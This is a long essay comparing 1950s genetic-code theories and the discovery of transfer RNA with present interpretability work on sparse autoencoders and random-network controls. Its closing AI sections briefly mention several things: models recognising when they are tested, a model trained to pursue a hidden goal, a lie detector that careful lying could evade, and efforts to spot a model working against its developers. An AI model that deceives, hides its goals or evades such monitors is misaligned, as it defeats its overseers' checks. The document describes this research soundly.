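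Refuting Gamow's scheme left a vast number of other overlapping codes, since a theorist could assign overlapping triplets to amino acids in any way. In Web of Stories' *Overlapping triplet code*, the biologist Sydney Brenner recalls a computer specialist's estimate that checking them all would have taken about 2,000 years, even on a machine a million times more powerful.

Brenner found an argument against all overlapping triplet codes. In such a code, four bases determine two neighbouring amino acids, and there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four bases. But 20 amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, so at least 144 pairs would be impossible. Biochemists did not yet have enough amino acid sequences to show that all 400 pairs occur, so Brenner at first used a statistical argument. He treated the known sequences as a sample and showed that such a sample would be unlikely if so many pairs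 were impossible.

The proof that Brenner published in 1957 needed no statistics. In an overlapping code, only four different triplets can follow any given triplet, so at most four different amino acids can follow it. If an amino acid has 17 different successors in known proteins, at least five triplets must code for it, because four would allow only 16. The same reasoning applies to the amino acids before it. Brenner worked out the minimum number of triplets for each amino acid by hand and got a total of 70. Only 64 triplets exist, so the code could not be overlapping.

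Brenner's proof assumes that the organisms whose proteins he used all share one code, but it assumes nothing about which amino acid each triplet codes for. In later work on mutants of a tobacco virus, altering one base usually changed only one amino acid, which supported the same conclusion without assuming a shared code.

### A code without commas

If triplets don't overlap, the cell needs a way to find where each one begins. The sequence GACCUGCUA could be read as GAC, CUG, CUA, but starting one base late would give ACC and UGC. In *Comma-less Codes*, a note for the RNA Tie Club, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered two solutions. The cell might start at one end and work along the sequence one triplet at a time, or the code might use only triplets that cannot be misread in this way. They had no evidence for or against the first solution, and they worked out the second.

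In their scheme, some triplets specify an amino acid and the rest are nonsense. Any amino acid may follow any other, so any two meaningful triplets may stand side by side, and the triplets that straddle the join must always be nonsense. The maximum number of meaningful triplets follows in two steps:

- AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU cannot be meaningful. Two copies of AAA in a row make AAAAAA, in which AAA also appears in the wrong places. That leaves 60 triplets.
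- The 60 fall into 20 groups of three, whose members differ only in where the cycle starts, such as AGU, GUA and UAG. Two copies of AGU make AGUAGU, which contains both GUA and UAG. At most one triplet from each group can therefore be meaningful.

So at most 20 triplets can be used. *Comma-less Codes* also had to show that 20 triplets can work together, because a maximum calculated this way can't always be reached. For words of two bases, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 6, but only 5 are possible.

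For triplets, Crick and his colleagues found a set that works. The bases have a fixed order, such as A, C, G, U, and a triplet is allowed if its middle base comes later in that order than its first, and its last base comes no later than its middle one. This allows 2 triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with U, for a total of 20. A reader who starts one base late always gets a forbidden triplet, because its middle base comes no later than its first. A reader who starts two bases late also always gets a forbidden triplet, because its last base comes later than its middle one.

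The scheme, published in 1957, used one simple requirement to explain why there are 20 amino acids and how the cell keeps its place when reading the sequence. Roth calls it "the most beautiful false theory in biochemistry" and writes that it dominated thinking about the code for the next few years. The columnist Brian Hayes remarks in *Ode to the Code* that some of the invented codes were so ingenious that the real one seemed a little disappointing.

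The code's inventors were more cautious about it than their admirers were. They opened their 1956 note with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is much subtler than argument, and ended it by saying that the idea might conceivably matter to biology but was a nice problem either way. In the published version, they called their arguments "too precarious for us to feel much confidence in" the code on theoretical grounds alone.

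The comma-free code was wrong because cells use the method that the note had set aside. The ribosome starts reading at a definite point, so a triplet can specify an amino acid even if the same three letters also appear where two other triplets meet. In the real code, 61 of the 64 triplets specify amino acids, including UUU, which the comma-free code excluded. An experiment disproved the comma-free code in 1961 by showing that RNA made only of U directs the production of a protein.

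### What the theorists achieved

Nobody deduced the meaning of a single codon. Even a correct comma-free code would not have revealed which triplet stands for which amino acid.

The theorists did make the problem precise. Before Gamow, biochemists had asked how cells arrange amino acids, and some had suggested that a series of specialised enzymes joined them one by one. Gamow asked how a sequence built from four kinds of unit can determine a sequence built from 20 kinds. The catalogue entry *GAMOW, George (Gamov)* quotes Crick's later praise for an abstract theory "not cluttered up with a lot of unnecessary chemical details". Because the problem was abstract, Brenner could eliminate a whole class of codes without knowing any of the chemistry.

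Gamow's mistakes were useful too. Watson and Crick were unimpressed by the list of amino acids in Gamow's manuscript and wrote their own, which turned out to be exactly right. *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) describes Gamow's wrong model as scaffolding for Crick's better one. In the 1955 note, Crick told the club that without Gamow most of them would have neglected the problem.

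Fry also suggests that theories of this kind tended to fail in biology because theorists could not allow for parts that nobody had discovered. In the mid-1950s, for example, nobody knew of messenger RNA. Brenner's proof did not require a complete list of parts, because he tested a consequence of an overlapping code against known proteins.

Stegmann read the theorists' papers, letters and unpublished notes to find out what they meant by "code". They meant more than a table matching bases to amino acids. A code was a sketch of a mechanism, built from ordinary molecules and processes, that explained how a nucleic acid could possibly put amino acids in order. Gamow's sketch included the holes. Crick's generalised version kept the overlapping triplets but dropped the holes, and the comma-free code left open whether amino acids attach to RNA directly. Such sketches are a reasonable way to begin,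 provided people remember that they describe only possible mechanisms.

### Why reaching 20 proved so little

Several incompatible codes could explain why proteins use 20 amino acids. One, by Gamow and the microbiologist Martynas Yčas, used non-overlapping triplets of bases and ignored the order of the bases within each triplet.

| Code | Main assumption | Route to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond (1954) | Turning a diamond over changes nothing | 2 central pairs × 10 combinations of top and bottom |
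| Combination (1955) | Only the three bases matter, not their order | 4 with all bases alike + 12 with two alike + 4 with none alike |
| Comma-free (1957) | No triplet can be misread | (64 − 4) ÷ 3 |

At most one of these schemes could be right, so getting the number 20 could not be strong evidence for any of them. The theorists also knew the answer they wanted when they chose their assumptions. Four bases and a few symmetries can be combined to give many different numbers, and a scheme that yielded 17 would probably have attracted little interest. Even the target was adjustable at first. According to Roth, Gamow began with a list of 25 amino acids and kept the first 20 because the code had no room for more. Yet in another part of the Web of Stories interview, Brenner says people thought "the magic number had been reached" with the diamond code.

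How strongly a match supports a theory depends on how easily a false theory could have produced it. None of the coding theorists seems to have asked how easily a false theory could produce the number 20. Some interpretability researchers now ask the same question about their own methods, and they can answer it by experiment.

### Interpreting a network that has learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read. Researchers therefore have a language model write a short explanation of each feature and then test how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active. They often take a high average score as a sign that the autoencoder has found what the network learned.

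Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether a network that has learned nothing would score any lower. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
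- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread, either throughout or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation

For each SAE, they picked 100 features at random. A language model explained each feature, then judged whether the words marked in a set of passages were the right ones for that feature.

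In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in small models. That fits an earlier study of one-layer networks, in which these scores did differ between the two.

The features that the SAEs found in the random networks were present in the activations. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and its explanation was correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the input. Language is sparse, since any one passage contains few of the possible words, and a random layer can preserve this sparsity. In the earlier example with red, green and blue, multiplying the activations by random weights would move the three arrows, but every activation would still be a sum of a few arrows, so an SAE could still find them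 even though the network had learned nothing about colour. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

Heap and colleagues could tell the trained and random networks apart with a different measurement, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low. Some features of the trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations, whereas in the random models a wider spread usually meant a worse explanation. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something real in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real there.

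### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 spots will pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. It cites examples from most of the field's methods, including Heap and colleagues' SAEs. As a remedy, it proposes running the same method on many randomised networks to see how often they do as well as the real one. If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

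The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, probes on every layer could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones far better than chance. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because the words themselves largely reveal it and random layers preserve it.

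Another probe used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end. So the trained layers had learned something about geography, but comparing them with guessing would have overstated how much, because much of the information was already in the embeddings.

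Random networks help less when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied.

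Interventions do settle which circuit is right. If we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the real system outputs 1, but someone who thinks B is the whole circuit would predict 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the claim that A is the whole circuit. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result. Removing each circuit, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models, would also help, because removing A alone would change nothing.

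The codes that yielded 20 amino acids were in a similar position to these circuits, and Brenner made more progress by testing a prediction of the candidate codes that the data contradicted. The paper's own historical comparisons are with neuroscience and psychology, not the genetic code.

### Controls and replies

Besides using random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained network. Each comparison tests a different claim. Many need no retraining, and 20 random versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Anyone with a network's design can scramble its weights, a check coding theorists lacked because they could not build a cell with a scrambled code. The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and, if several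 fit equally well, report them all.

Some researchers would reply that the failures come from particular methods and that better methods will remove them. The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines for probes, were statistical controls under other names. Other researchers think that a network implements one true algorithm and that their job is to find it, but they too need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. Engineers who judge an explanation by its usefulness on a task still need to know whether a meaningless explanation would have been just as useful.

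Others propose choosing the simplest explanation that fits. The paper accepts simplicity as a guide but notes that competing explanations are often equally simple, as A and B are. The comma-free code suggests a stronger objection, which the paper does not make. That code was neater than the one cells use, so a preference for simplicity would have favoured the wrong answer.

The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That seems right, and the exemption would have covered *Comma-less Codes*, which plainly presented its idea as a guess. The exemption ends when other people start to build on the guess, and by Roth's account they built on the comma-free code before anyone had tested it.

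## Cell-free protein synthesis and the discovery of transfer RNA

While the theorists were counting triplets, Paul Zamecnik's group of biochemists at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston was working out the steps of protein synthesis in test tubes, with no theory of the code to guide them. Zamecnik had drawn the 1953 diagram of energy flow. Pederson (2011), in *Paul C. Zamecnik*, writes that he started out in medicine and never thought of himself as a molecular biologist.

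The Harvard Gazette (2010) traces the work to a 1938 autopsy. The body contained a great deal of fat and very little protein, and Zamecnik began to wonder how the body makes protein. The biochemists he asked only shrugged. After the Second World War he approached the question through cancer, looking for differences in how tumours and healthy tissues make protein. Much of the field also started in cancer research, and Rheinberger, in *A Brief History of Protein Biosynthesis and Ribosome Research*, explains that it benefited from the large sums available for that research after the war. That is why most of the work in the 1950s used animal tissue, especially rat liver, although bacteria seem the obvious choice in hindsight.

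### Following a radioactive label

In the 1940s biochemists had two main ideas about how cells join amino acids. Max Bergmann and Joseph Fruton thought that the enzymes that digest proteins by breaking the bonds between amino acids might also make those bonds by working in reverse. Fritz Lipmann and Herman Kalckar thought that a cell first had to put energy into the amino acids, through some compound containing phosphate. In *An Historical Account of Protein Synthesis, with Current Overtones* (1969), Zamecnik recalled that the question was still open around 1950, when he and a colleague ended a review with Robert Frost's lines about people guessing at a secret.

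Biochemists needed a way to detect small amounts of new protein in tissue already full of old protein. Radioactive carbon, a by-product of nuclear reactors, became widely available after the war, and Robert Loftfield, a chemist at MIT who later joined Zamecnik, built it into the amino acids alanine and glycine. An experimenter could now give a labelled amino acid to living tissue, wait, and add acid. Acid makes protein clump together and leaves free amino acids in solution, so the radioactivity of the clumps shows how much of the label has gone into protein.

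Experiments on whole animals were hard to interpret, because nobody could control how far the animal's own amino acids diluted the label. Zamecnik's group used slices of rat liver instead. In one early experiment they added dinitrophenol, a poison that interferes with how cells make ATP, and it stopped all uptake of the label into protein. This supported Lipmann's view that protein synthesis needs energy. It also made it less likely that the labelled amino acids were merely sticking to existing protein, since sticking needs no ATP.

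Fry notes that Zamecnik still accepted the reversed-digestion theory in 1950. Because the measurement didn't depend on either theory, it could eventually provide evidence against the one its users preferred.

Uptake of the label did not prove that new protein was forming. Some of the early "incorporations" reported by various laboratories turned out to be turnover reactions, in which the label entered the material without any net building of chains. Rheinberger describes ruling this out as one of the field's biggest worries between 1950 and 1955. According to Fry, a 1954 paper by Zamecnik and Elizabeth Keller confirmed that uptake in the rat-liver system reflected new protein. The group had therefore relied on its assay for about six years while still checking what it measured.

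### Breaking the cells open

A slice of liver consists of whole cells, so an experimenter cannot remove one component and see what happens. From 1948 to 1951 the group tried to get protein synthesis to continue in a homogenate, which is ground-up tissue. This work was the start of their cell-free system, in which the contents of broken-open cells still carry out a process in a test tube.

Philip Siekevitz separated the homogenate by spinning it in a centrifuge at increasing speeds. The nuclei sank first, then the mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, and then microsomes, tiny particles rich in RNA. Microsomes later proved to be ribosomes attached to scraps of membrane. The clear liquid that remained is called the soluble fraction.

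Most of the label in the new protein was in the microsomes, which suggested that protein forms there. But when Siekevitz tested each fraction alone, none of them took up amino acids, including the microsomes. When he recombined the microsomes with the liquid, the activity returned to the level of the original homogenate.

The recombination experiment was more informative than the location of the label. Someone who looked only at where the radioactivity ended up would have studied the microsomes and thrown away the liquid that led to the next two discoveries.

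By 1953 the group had a gentler way of grinding the liver and a centrifuge that could spin samples at about 100,000 times the force of gravity, enough to sink all the microsomes. They could now show that cell-free protein synthesis required microsomes, the soluble fraction, and ATP with a system to replenish it.

### How cells activate amino acids

Mahlon Hoagland joined the group towards the end of that year. He had meant to be a surgeon until he caught tuberculosis, and had then spent a year in Lipmann's laboratory (Pederson, 2011, *Mahlon Hoagland*). Lipmann had long suspected that cells energise amino acids before joining them, but Hoagland recalled with some puzzlement that "no one was working on the problem" there. A colleague in Lipmann's laboratory was using an assay for a different reaction, and Hoagland took it to Zamecnik's laboratory and tried it on amino acids.

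ATP has a chain of three phosphates. Hoagland's idea was that an enzyme joins the amino acid to AMP, the part of ATP that keeps one phosphate, and releases the other two together as pyrophosphate:

amino acid + ATP → amino acid–AMP + pyrophosphate

The activated amino acid is hard to detect because very little of it exists at any moment and it stays on the enzyme. But the reaction also runs backwards, so if an experimenter adds radioactive pyrophosphate, some of it will combine with the activated amino acid to form radioactive ATP. Radioactive ATP that appears only when amino acids are present is therefore a sign that the forward reaction is taking place. Hoagland found this sign in the soluble fraction. As a separate check, he used hydroxylamine, a chemical that captures activated amino acids.

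Hoagland published the result in 1955. In 1956 he, Keller and Zamecnik reported early evidence that different amino acids have different activating enzymes, and other laboratories soon isolated some of them. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, Zamecnik's 1953 diagram had an arrow from ATP to activated amino acids, and Hoagland had now found the activity it stood for.

### Leucine where it did not belong

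Late in 1955 Zamecnik wanted to know whether the cell-free system was also making RNA. ATP is a building block of RNA, so he added radioactive ATP to one tube and looked for radioactive RNA. In a parallel tube he used ordinary ATP and radioactive leucine, an amino acid. RNA contains no amino acids, so the RNA from that tube should not have been radioactive, but it was. This is Rheinberger's account, based on Zamecnik's notebook. In Pederson's memoir the labelled building block is CTP and the experiment takes place earlier, but the discovery also comes from a control. In *RNA is an intermediary between DNA and protein*, a collection of video interviews from DNA from the Beginning, Zamecnik discusses the role of "pseudo-serendipity" in finding the missing RNA.

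A surprising result from a single tube was weak evidence. The leucine might have been only loosely stuck to the RNA, or the sample might have contained some labelled protein. Even if the leucine was firmly attached, the attachment could have been a side reaction unrelated to making protein. Hoagland, Zamecnik, Mary Stephenson and others spent the next two years testing these possibilities.

They incubated the soluble fraction, about 5% of which was RNA, with ATP and radioactive leucine. The leucine attached to small RNA molecules by a covalent bond, the strong kind that holds molecules together. An enzyme that destroys RNA prevented the attachment but not the activation. The cell therefore activates the amino acid first and then attaches it to RNA.

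Hoagland then tested whether the attached leucine becomes part of a protein. He labelled the RNA with radioactive leucine, precipitated it with acid to remove free leucine and ATP, and mixed it with microsomes. Most of the radioactivity moved quickly from the RNA to protein. He also added a large excess of ordinary leucine. If the radioactive leucine had first come off the RNA, the excess would have diluted it and very little label would have reached the protein. Since most of it did, the leucine must have passed directly from the RNA into the growing chain. Hoagland later called the few hours of this experiment the most suspenseful and exciting of his professional life.

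By 1958 the group could describe protein synthesis as a series of steps, each with its own requirements and its own test.

| Step | What it needs | How the group detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the amino acid | ATP and an activating enzyme, but no RNA | Radioactive pyrophosphate turns up in ATP |
| Attachment to soluble RNA | The activated amino acid, its enzyme and intact RNA | Radioactive leucine turns up on RNA |
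| Transfer to protein | Microsomes and GTP, a relative of ATP | The label moves from RNA to protein despite excess free leucine |

The new molecule was first called soluble RNA and later renamed transfer RNA. Biochemists had overlooked it because their methods were not sensitive enough to detect it beside the much more plentiful ribosomal RNA.

### Crick's adaptors

Crick had predicted something very similar. In *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis* (1955), the note in which he criticised Gamow's diamonds, he asked how any nucleic acid could recognise amino acids by shape. Valine, leucine and isoleucine, for example, have similar oily side chains. To tell them apart, a template would need oily hollows of slightly different shapes, and Crick could see none. DNA instead has a specific pattern of places where hydrogen bonds can form.

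Crick therefore proposed that amino acids never touch the template. An enzyme would join each one to a small adaptor molecule, which would form hydrogen bonds with the right place on the template. In the simplest version there would be 20 adaptors and 20 enzymes. He had no evidence that adaptors existed, and suggested they were too scarce for anyone to have noticed.

Few people liked Crick's adaptor idea. Watson wrote back, "Dislike adapters." Crick presented it in London in February 1956, and Brenner recalled 58 years later that biochemists in the audience objected that they would already have found the 20 enzymes it required if those enzymes existed. Hoagland had reported the activation reaction the year before, but neither side knew what the other was doing. That June, Crick and Zamecnik attended the same small conference in New Hampshire. Zamecnik left before Crick's talk, and Crick either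 missed Zamecnik's or did not see its implications. Hoagland finally heard about adaptors from Watson at the end of 1956. He resented being told how to interpret his own result, but he saw at once that Watson was right.

Crick was slower to make the connection. Pederson describes him visiting Boston in 1957, elated that the discovery had confirmed his prediction, but the letters and lectures that Fry quotes conflict with this account. Crick had imagined an adaptor of about three bases. Zamecnik's unpublished measurements put soluble RNA at about 60, which Crick thought too large to get into the microsomes. He suggested that the activating enzymes cut it into pieces of three. The Boston laboratory looked for such pieces from 1957 to 1959, and late in 1960 Hoagland and Lucy Comly reported that they had found no sign of them. Zamecnik had already noticed that an enzyme would probably need more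 than three bases to recognise the right adaptor.

### Did the prediction matter?

The National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* tells this story from the theorists' side, describing how Crick postulated a second kind of RNA that captures amino acids and fits them into the growing protein. Fry looked for evidence that this hypothesis had influenced working scientists and found very little, but the Library's account, read on its own, could leave the impression that experimenters then went and found what Crick had described.

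The evidence comes partly from the sequence of events above and partly from citation counts up to February 2020. Crick's note had been cited 54 times, mostly in retrospective reviews, while the four main papers by Hoagland and his colleagues had each been cited between 414 and 849 times. Hoagland's 1955 report had six citations in its first year and 23 in its second. Fry also searched six leading journals for the phrase "adaptor hypothesis" and found it in only 34 research articles over 65 years.

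These counts probably exaggerate the difference. Crick never published the note, so few people could have cited it. His 1957 lecture, which repeated the hypothesis, has more than 2,600 citations. Fry excludes nearly all of them because the citing articles do not use the phrase, but a researcher who took adaptors for granted had little reason to use it.

Fry also writes that nobody ever tested the hypothesis experimentally. That is hard to reconcile with *On the Role of Soluble Ribonucleic Acid in Coding for Amino Acids*, by Chapeville, Lipmann and colleagues (1962), which cites Crick's lecture as its first reference. They attached the amino acid cysteine to its transfer RNA, then chemically changed the cysteine into alanine while it was still attached. In a cell-free system, the alanine went into protein where cysteine belonged. So the ribosome places an amino acid according to the RNA that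 carries it, whatever the amino acid is, as Crick's hypothesis requires. The theory also influenced experiments by leading researchers to search for three-base adaptors, though that was the wrong direction.

Fry's main point still holds. The Boston group found transfer RNA without the hypothesis, and Hoagland himself concluded that theory "neither substituted for nor guided" their work.

Fry rejects two explanations for why so few people took up Crick's idea, even though it was correct. The first is that it had too little time before the experiments overtook it, but some theories have won acceptance within one to three years. The second is that too few people had heard of it, but Crick presented it at two meetings in 1956. Fry suggests, more tentatively, that biochemists distrusted theory, that Crick was still an outsider from physics, and that biochemists had little sympathy for molecular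 biologists who claimed to have a superior approach.

All of this may be true, but a plainer explanation is that Crick's note gave experimenters almost nothing to do. It described a scarce molecule of unknown chemistry but gave no method for finding it. Hoagland's papers described tests that any well-equipped laboratory could repeat, and within about two years groups in Sweden, Japan, the Netherlands and several American cities were studying the same step. Nirenberg and Matthaei later used a cell-free system from bacteria to identify the first codon, which they reported in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (1961).

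Crick's adaptor theory did not help anyone find transfer RNA, but it did help biologists understand the molecule once it was found. *The Roles of RNA in the Synthesis of Protein* lists two functions of transfer RNA: it holds the amino acid in an activated state, ready to form a bond, and it matches the amino acid to the message. Zamecnik's group discovered the first by studying how protein synthesis gets its energy. They suspected that the RNA also had something to do with the order of the amino acids, but their account of this was vague, whereas Crick had explained exactly what an adaptor was for.

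### What a sparse autoencoder's scores measure

Zamecnik's group could measure how much protein a tube was making on any given day. Sparse autoencoder researchers also have metrics, but it is less clear what they measure.

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion examples of activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They tried SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features and found that many of the features were fairly easy to interpret. Other groups took up the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on it, hoping it would turn any activation into something a person could read.

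Researchers mostly judged an SAE by two scores. Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the SAE's version of them. Sparsity is the number of features the SAE uses for each input, and fewer is better. An SAE that uses more features can copy the activations more closely, so improving one score tends to worsen the other. To compare designs, researchers plot the two scores against each other and look for the least error at each level of sparsity.

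An SAE can do well on both scores and still learn the wrong features. In the earlier colour example, an SAE with separate features for red and green needs both to copy the activations (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with a single "yellow" feature in that direction copies them exactly using one feature, so it gets the better score even though the network has no feature for yellow.

A third measure comes closer to an assay. Researchers replace the network's activations with the SAE's copy, let the network carry on from there, and see how well it still predicts the next word. This resembles Siekevitz's recombination experiment, since it asks whether the recovered parts can do the work of the original. They usually report the result as "loss recovered", where loss is a measure of prediction error:

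loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) ÷ (loss with activations wiped out − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss with the activations wiped out is 13. Then the SAE has recovered 1 − 1/11, or about 91%.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that this result is misleading, because a network whose activations have been wiped out predicts so badly that almost anything looks good beside it. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also a much bigger setback than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last small improvements take enormous amounts of computing power. Bushnaq therefore estimates the computing power needed to train an ordinary model that predicts as well as the one with the SAE inserted. By this rough estimate, the best result was about a tenth of the computing power used to train the original model, for an SAE with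 16 million features that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. Most others were probably between a hundredth and a tenth.

Siekevitz did not have this problem, because he compared the recombined fractions with the whole homogenate by the amount of label in protein, which meant the same thing at every level. If he had recovered a tenth of the activity, he would have known that something important was still missing.

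Several people who replied to Bushnaq agreed that loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are. One pointed out that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well. Another thought SAEs might be useful despite the damage and that researchers should judge them by what they help people do. The history gives this last view some support, because a liver homogenate has lost nearly everything a living liver can do, yet it was good enough to reveal transfer RNA. But Zamecnik's group could trust this crude system because they could check separately that it was still making protein.

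Bushnaq has also proposed a much harder test of understanding, which is to write by hand, rather than train, a program that can hold a conversation. Others doubt that any short, readable program of this kind exists. One suggestion was to start with models trained on simple children's stories. Some of these models have only one or two layers.

### Proxy tasks

DeepMind's team came to think it had spent 2024 improving the wrong metrics. It had found SAE designs with lower error at a given sparsity, but could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low the error had to be before an SAE could be trusted. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped.

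The team learned more from what it calls proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models whose success would count as progress towards a larger goal. One was to train probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, and test them on examples unlike those they had learned from. For instance, an ordinary probe trained to flag dangerous requests may pick up on an accident of wording in its training examples and fail when the wording changes. A probe that can use only a few understandable features ought to rely on the danger itself, and so still work when the wording changes. The team predicted that SAE probes would do better for this reason, but they mostly didn't.

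SAEs gave similarly poor results on unlearning, which means making a model lose a particular piece of knowledge while leaving the rest intact. A clean list of features should make this easy, because one could switch off the relevant ones. When Anthropic researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested, a simpler method, adjusting the model's activations along a single direction, worked at least as well as SAEs.

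Each of these tests could have come out in favour of SAEs. In that respect, they are more like the excess leucine in Hoagland's experiment than like reconstruction error, which can keep improving whether or not the features are real.

SAEs did better when researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. Researchers used them to find that a language model has internal signals for whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing, and SAEs helped them notice that a model was planning ahead. SAEs also helped in an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked colleagues to identify it. DeepMind's team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that someone who already knows what to study will usually do better by collecting examples of it. The team cut back its work on SAEs because it thought they had received more effort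 than their usefulness justified.

Many people hoped SAEs would recover the network's own features, and SAEs that did so should have been good at the tasks they failed. Those tasks were arguably unfair to SAEs as a tool for discovery, because the researchers already knew the target in each one and could design a simpler method around it. A search for hidden goals is a better test of discovery, and SAEs have had some success there.

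Proxy tasks have their own risks. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully. Zamecnik's group faced the same kind of problem with turnover reactions and dealt with it by checking the assay itself.

The comparison with Zamecnik is this report's own, and it supports the DeepMind team's call for proxy tasks better than its call for a clear link to a goal that matters. The Boston group could measure its progress from early on, but its connection to cancer soon weakened as Zamecnik and his colleagues became more interested in how the machinery works. Their great discoveries were about cells in general. If someone had insisted in 1953 that every experiment bring them closer to understanding tumours, they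 might never have looked for RNA in the soluble fraction. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and says that a proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that might turn out to be false, which Hoagland's transfer experiment would easily have provided.

At the start of 2026, DeepMind's team was still interested in SAEs for tasks such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers, though it no longer considered this a neglected area. Theorists, including Ivanitskiy and colleagues in their 2026 proofs, are still studying the superposition that SAEs are supposed to undo. But treating a better reconstruction score as progress in itself has lost support.

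## Messenger RNA and the mistaken belief about ribosomes

By 1958 Zamecnik's group had shown how amino acids reach the ribosome, but not what determines their order in a protein. Ribosomes contain a lot of RNA, and most researchers wrongly assumed that this RNA was a copy of a gene and served as the template for one protein. On this view, a cell has a different kind of ribosome for every protein it makes, and a ribosome that makes insulin can make nothing else. Sydney Brenner, François Jacob and Matthew Meselson called this the "one gene–one ribosome–one protein" hypothesis and refuted it in 1961.

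### Why the ribosome looked like the template

Biologists had good reasons to believe it. DNA stays in the nucleus of an animal cell while protein forms outside, so something has to carry the sequence out. In 1956 laboratories in Germany and California showed that RNA from the tobacco mosaic virus, stripped of its protein, could infect a plant and produce complete new viruses, so RNA can specify protein. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and experiments with radioactive amino acids had shown that new protein forms there.

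But all of this would also be true if the ribosome were a general-purpose machine that took its instructions from some other RNA. Biologists knew that ribosomal RNA and new protein were in the same place, and inferred that the RNA determined the protein. Nobody had given a ribosome new instructions to see whether it would make a different protein. Fry notes that nobody in the 1950s had a messenger in mind or searched for one, so the dominant theory was that ribosomal RNA carried the instructions.

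### Facts that did not fit

When phage T2 infects *E. coli*, the bacterium stops making its own proteins and within minutes is making the phage's. If each protein needs its own ribosomes, the cell should be building many new ones, yet its total RNA hardly changes. In 1956 Elliot Volkin and Lazarus Astrachan, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, gave infected bacteria radioactive phosphorus and found that they made a little new RNA. The proportions of its four bases resembled those of the phage's DNA, with U in place of T, rather than those of the bacterium's own RNA. The new RNA also broke down within minutes. Volkin and Astrachan thought it might be raw material for making phage DNA.

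Two years later Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin, in Moscow, compared the DNA and RNA of 19 species of bacteria. The share of G and C in the DNA ranged from about 30% to more than 70%. If a cell's RNA consisted mainly of copies of its genes, the RNA's composition should have varied just as widely, but it was nearly the same in every species. Belozersky and Spirin did find a slight trend in the expected direction, and suggested that a small part of the RNA might match the DNA.

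Ribosomal RNA was also too uniform in size. In bacteria its two large molecules are about 1,500 and 3,000 bases long, while proteins range from a few dozen amino acids to thousands. And it was too stable. Bacteria can start and stop making an enzyme within minutes, but in 1960 Cedric Davern and Meselson showed that ribosomal RNA survives intact for generations. If ribosomal RNA carried the instructions for proteins, a bacterium that no longer needed an enzyme would still have all the ribosomes for making it.

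### A gene that works at once

The strongest evidence against a stable template came from an experiment on how *E. coli* controls the enzyme that digests lactose. Arthur Pardee, an American biochemist visiting Paris, did the work with Jacob and Jacques Monod, and they published the main results in 1959.

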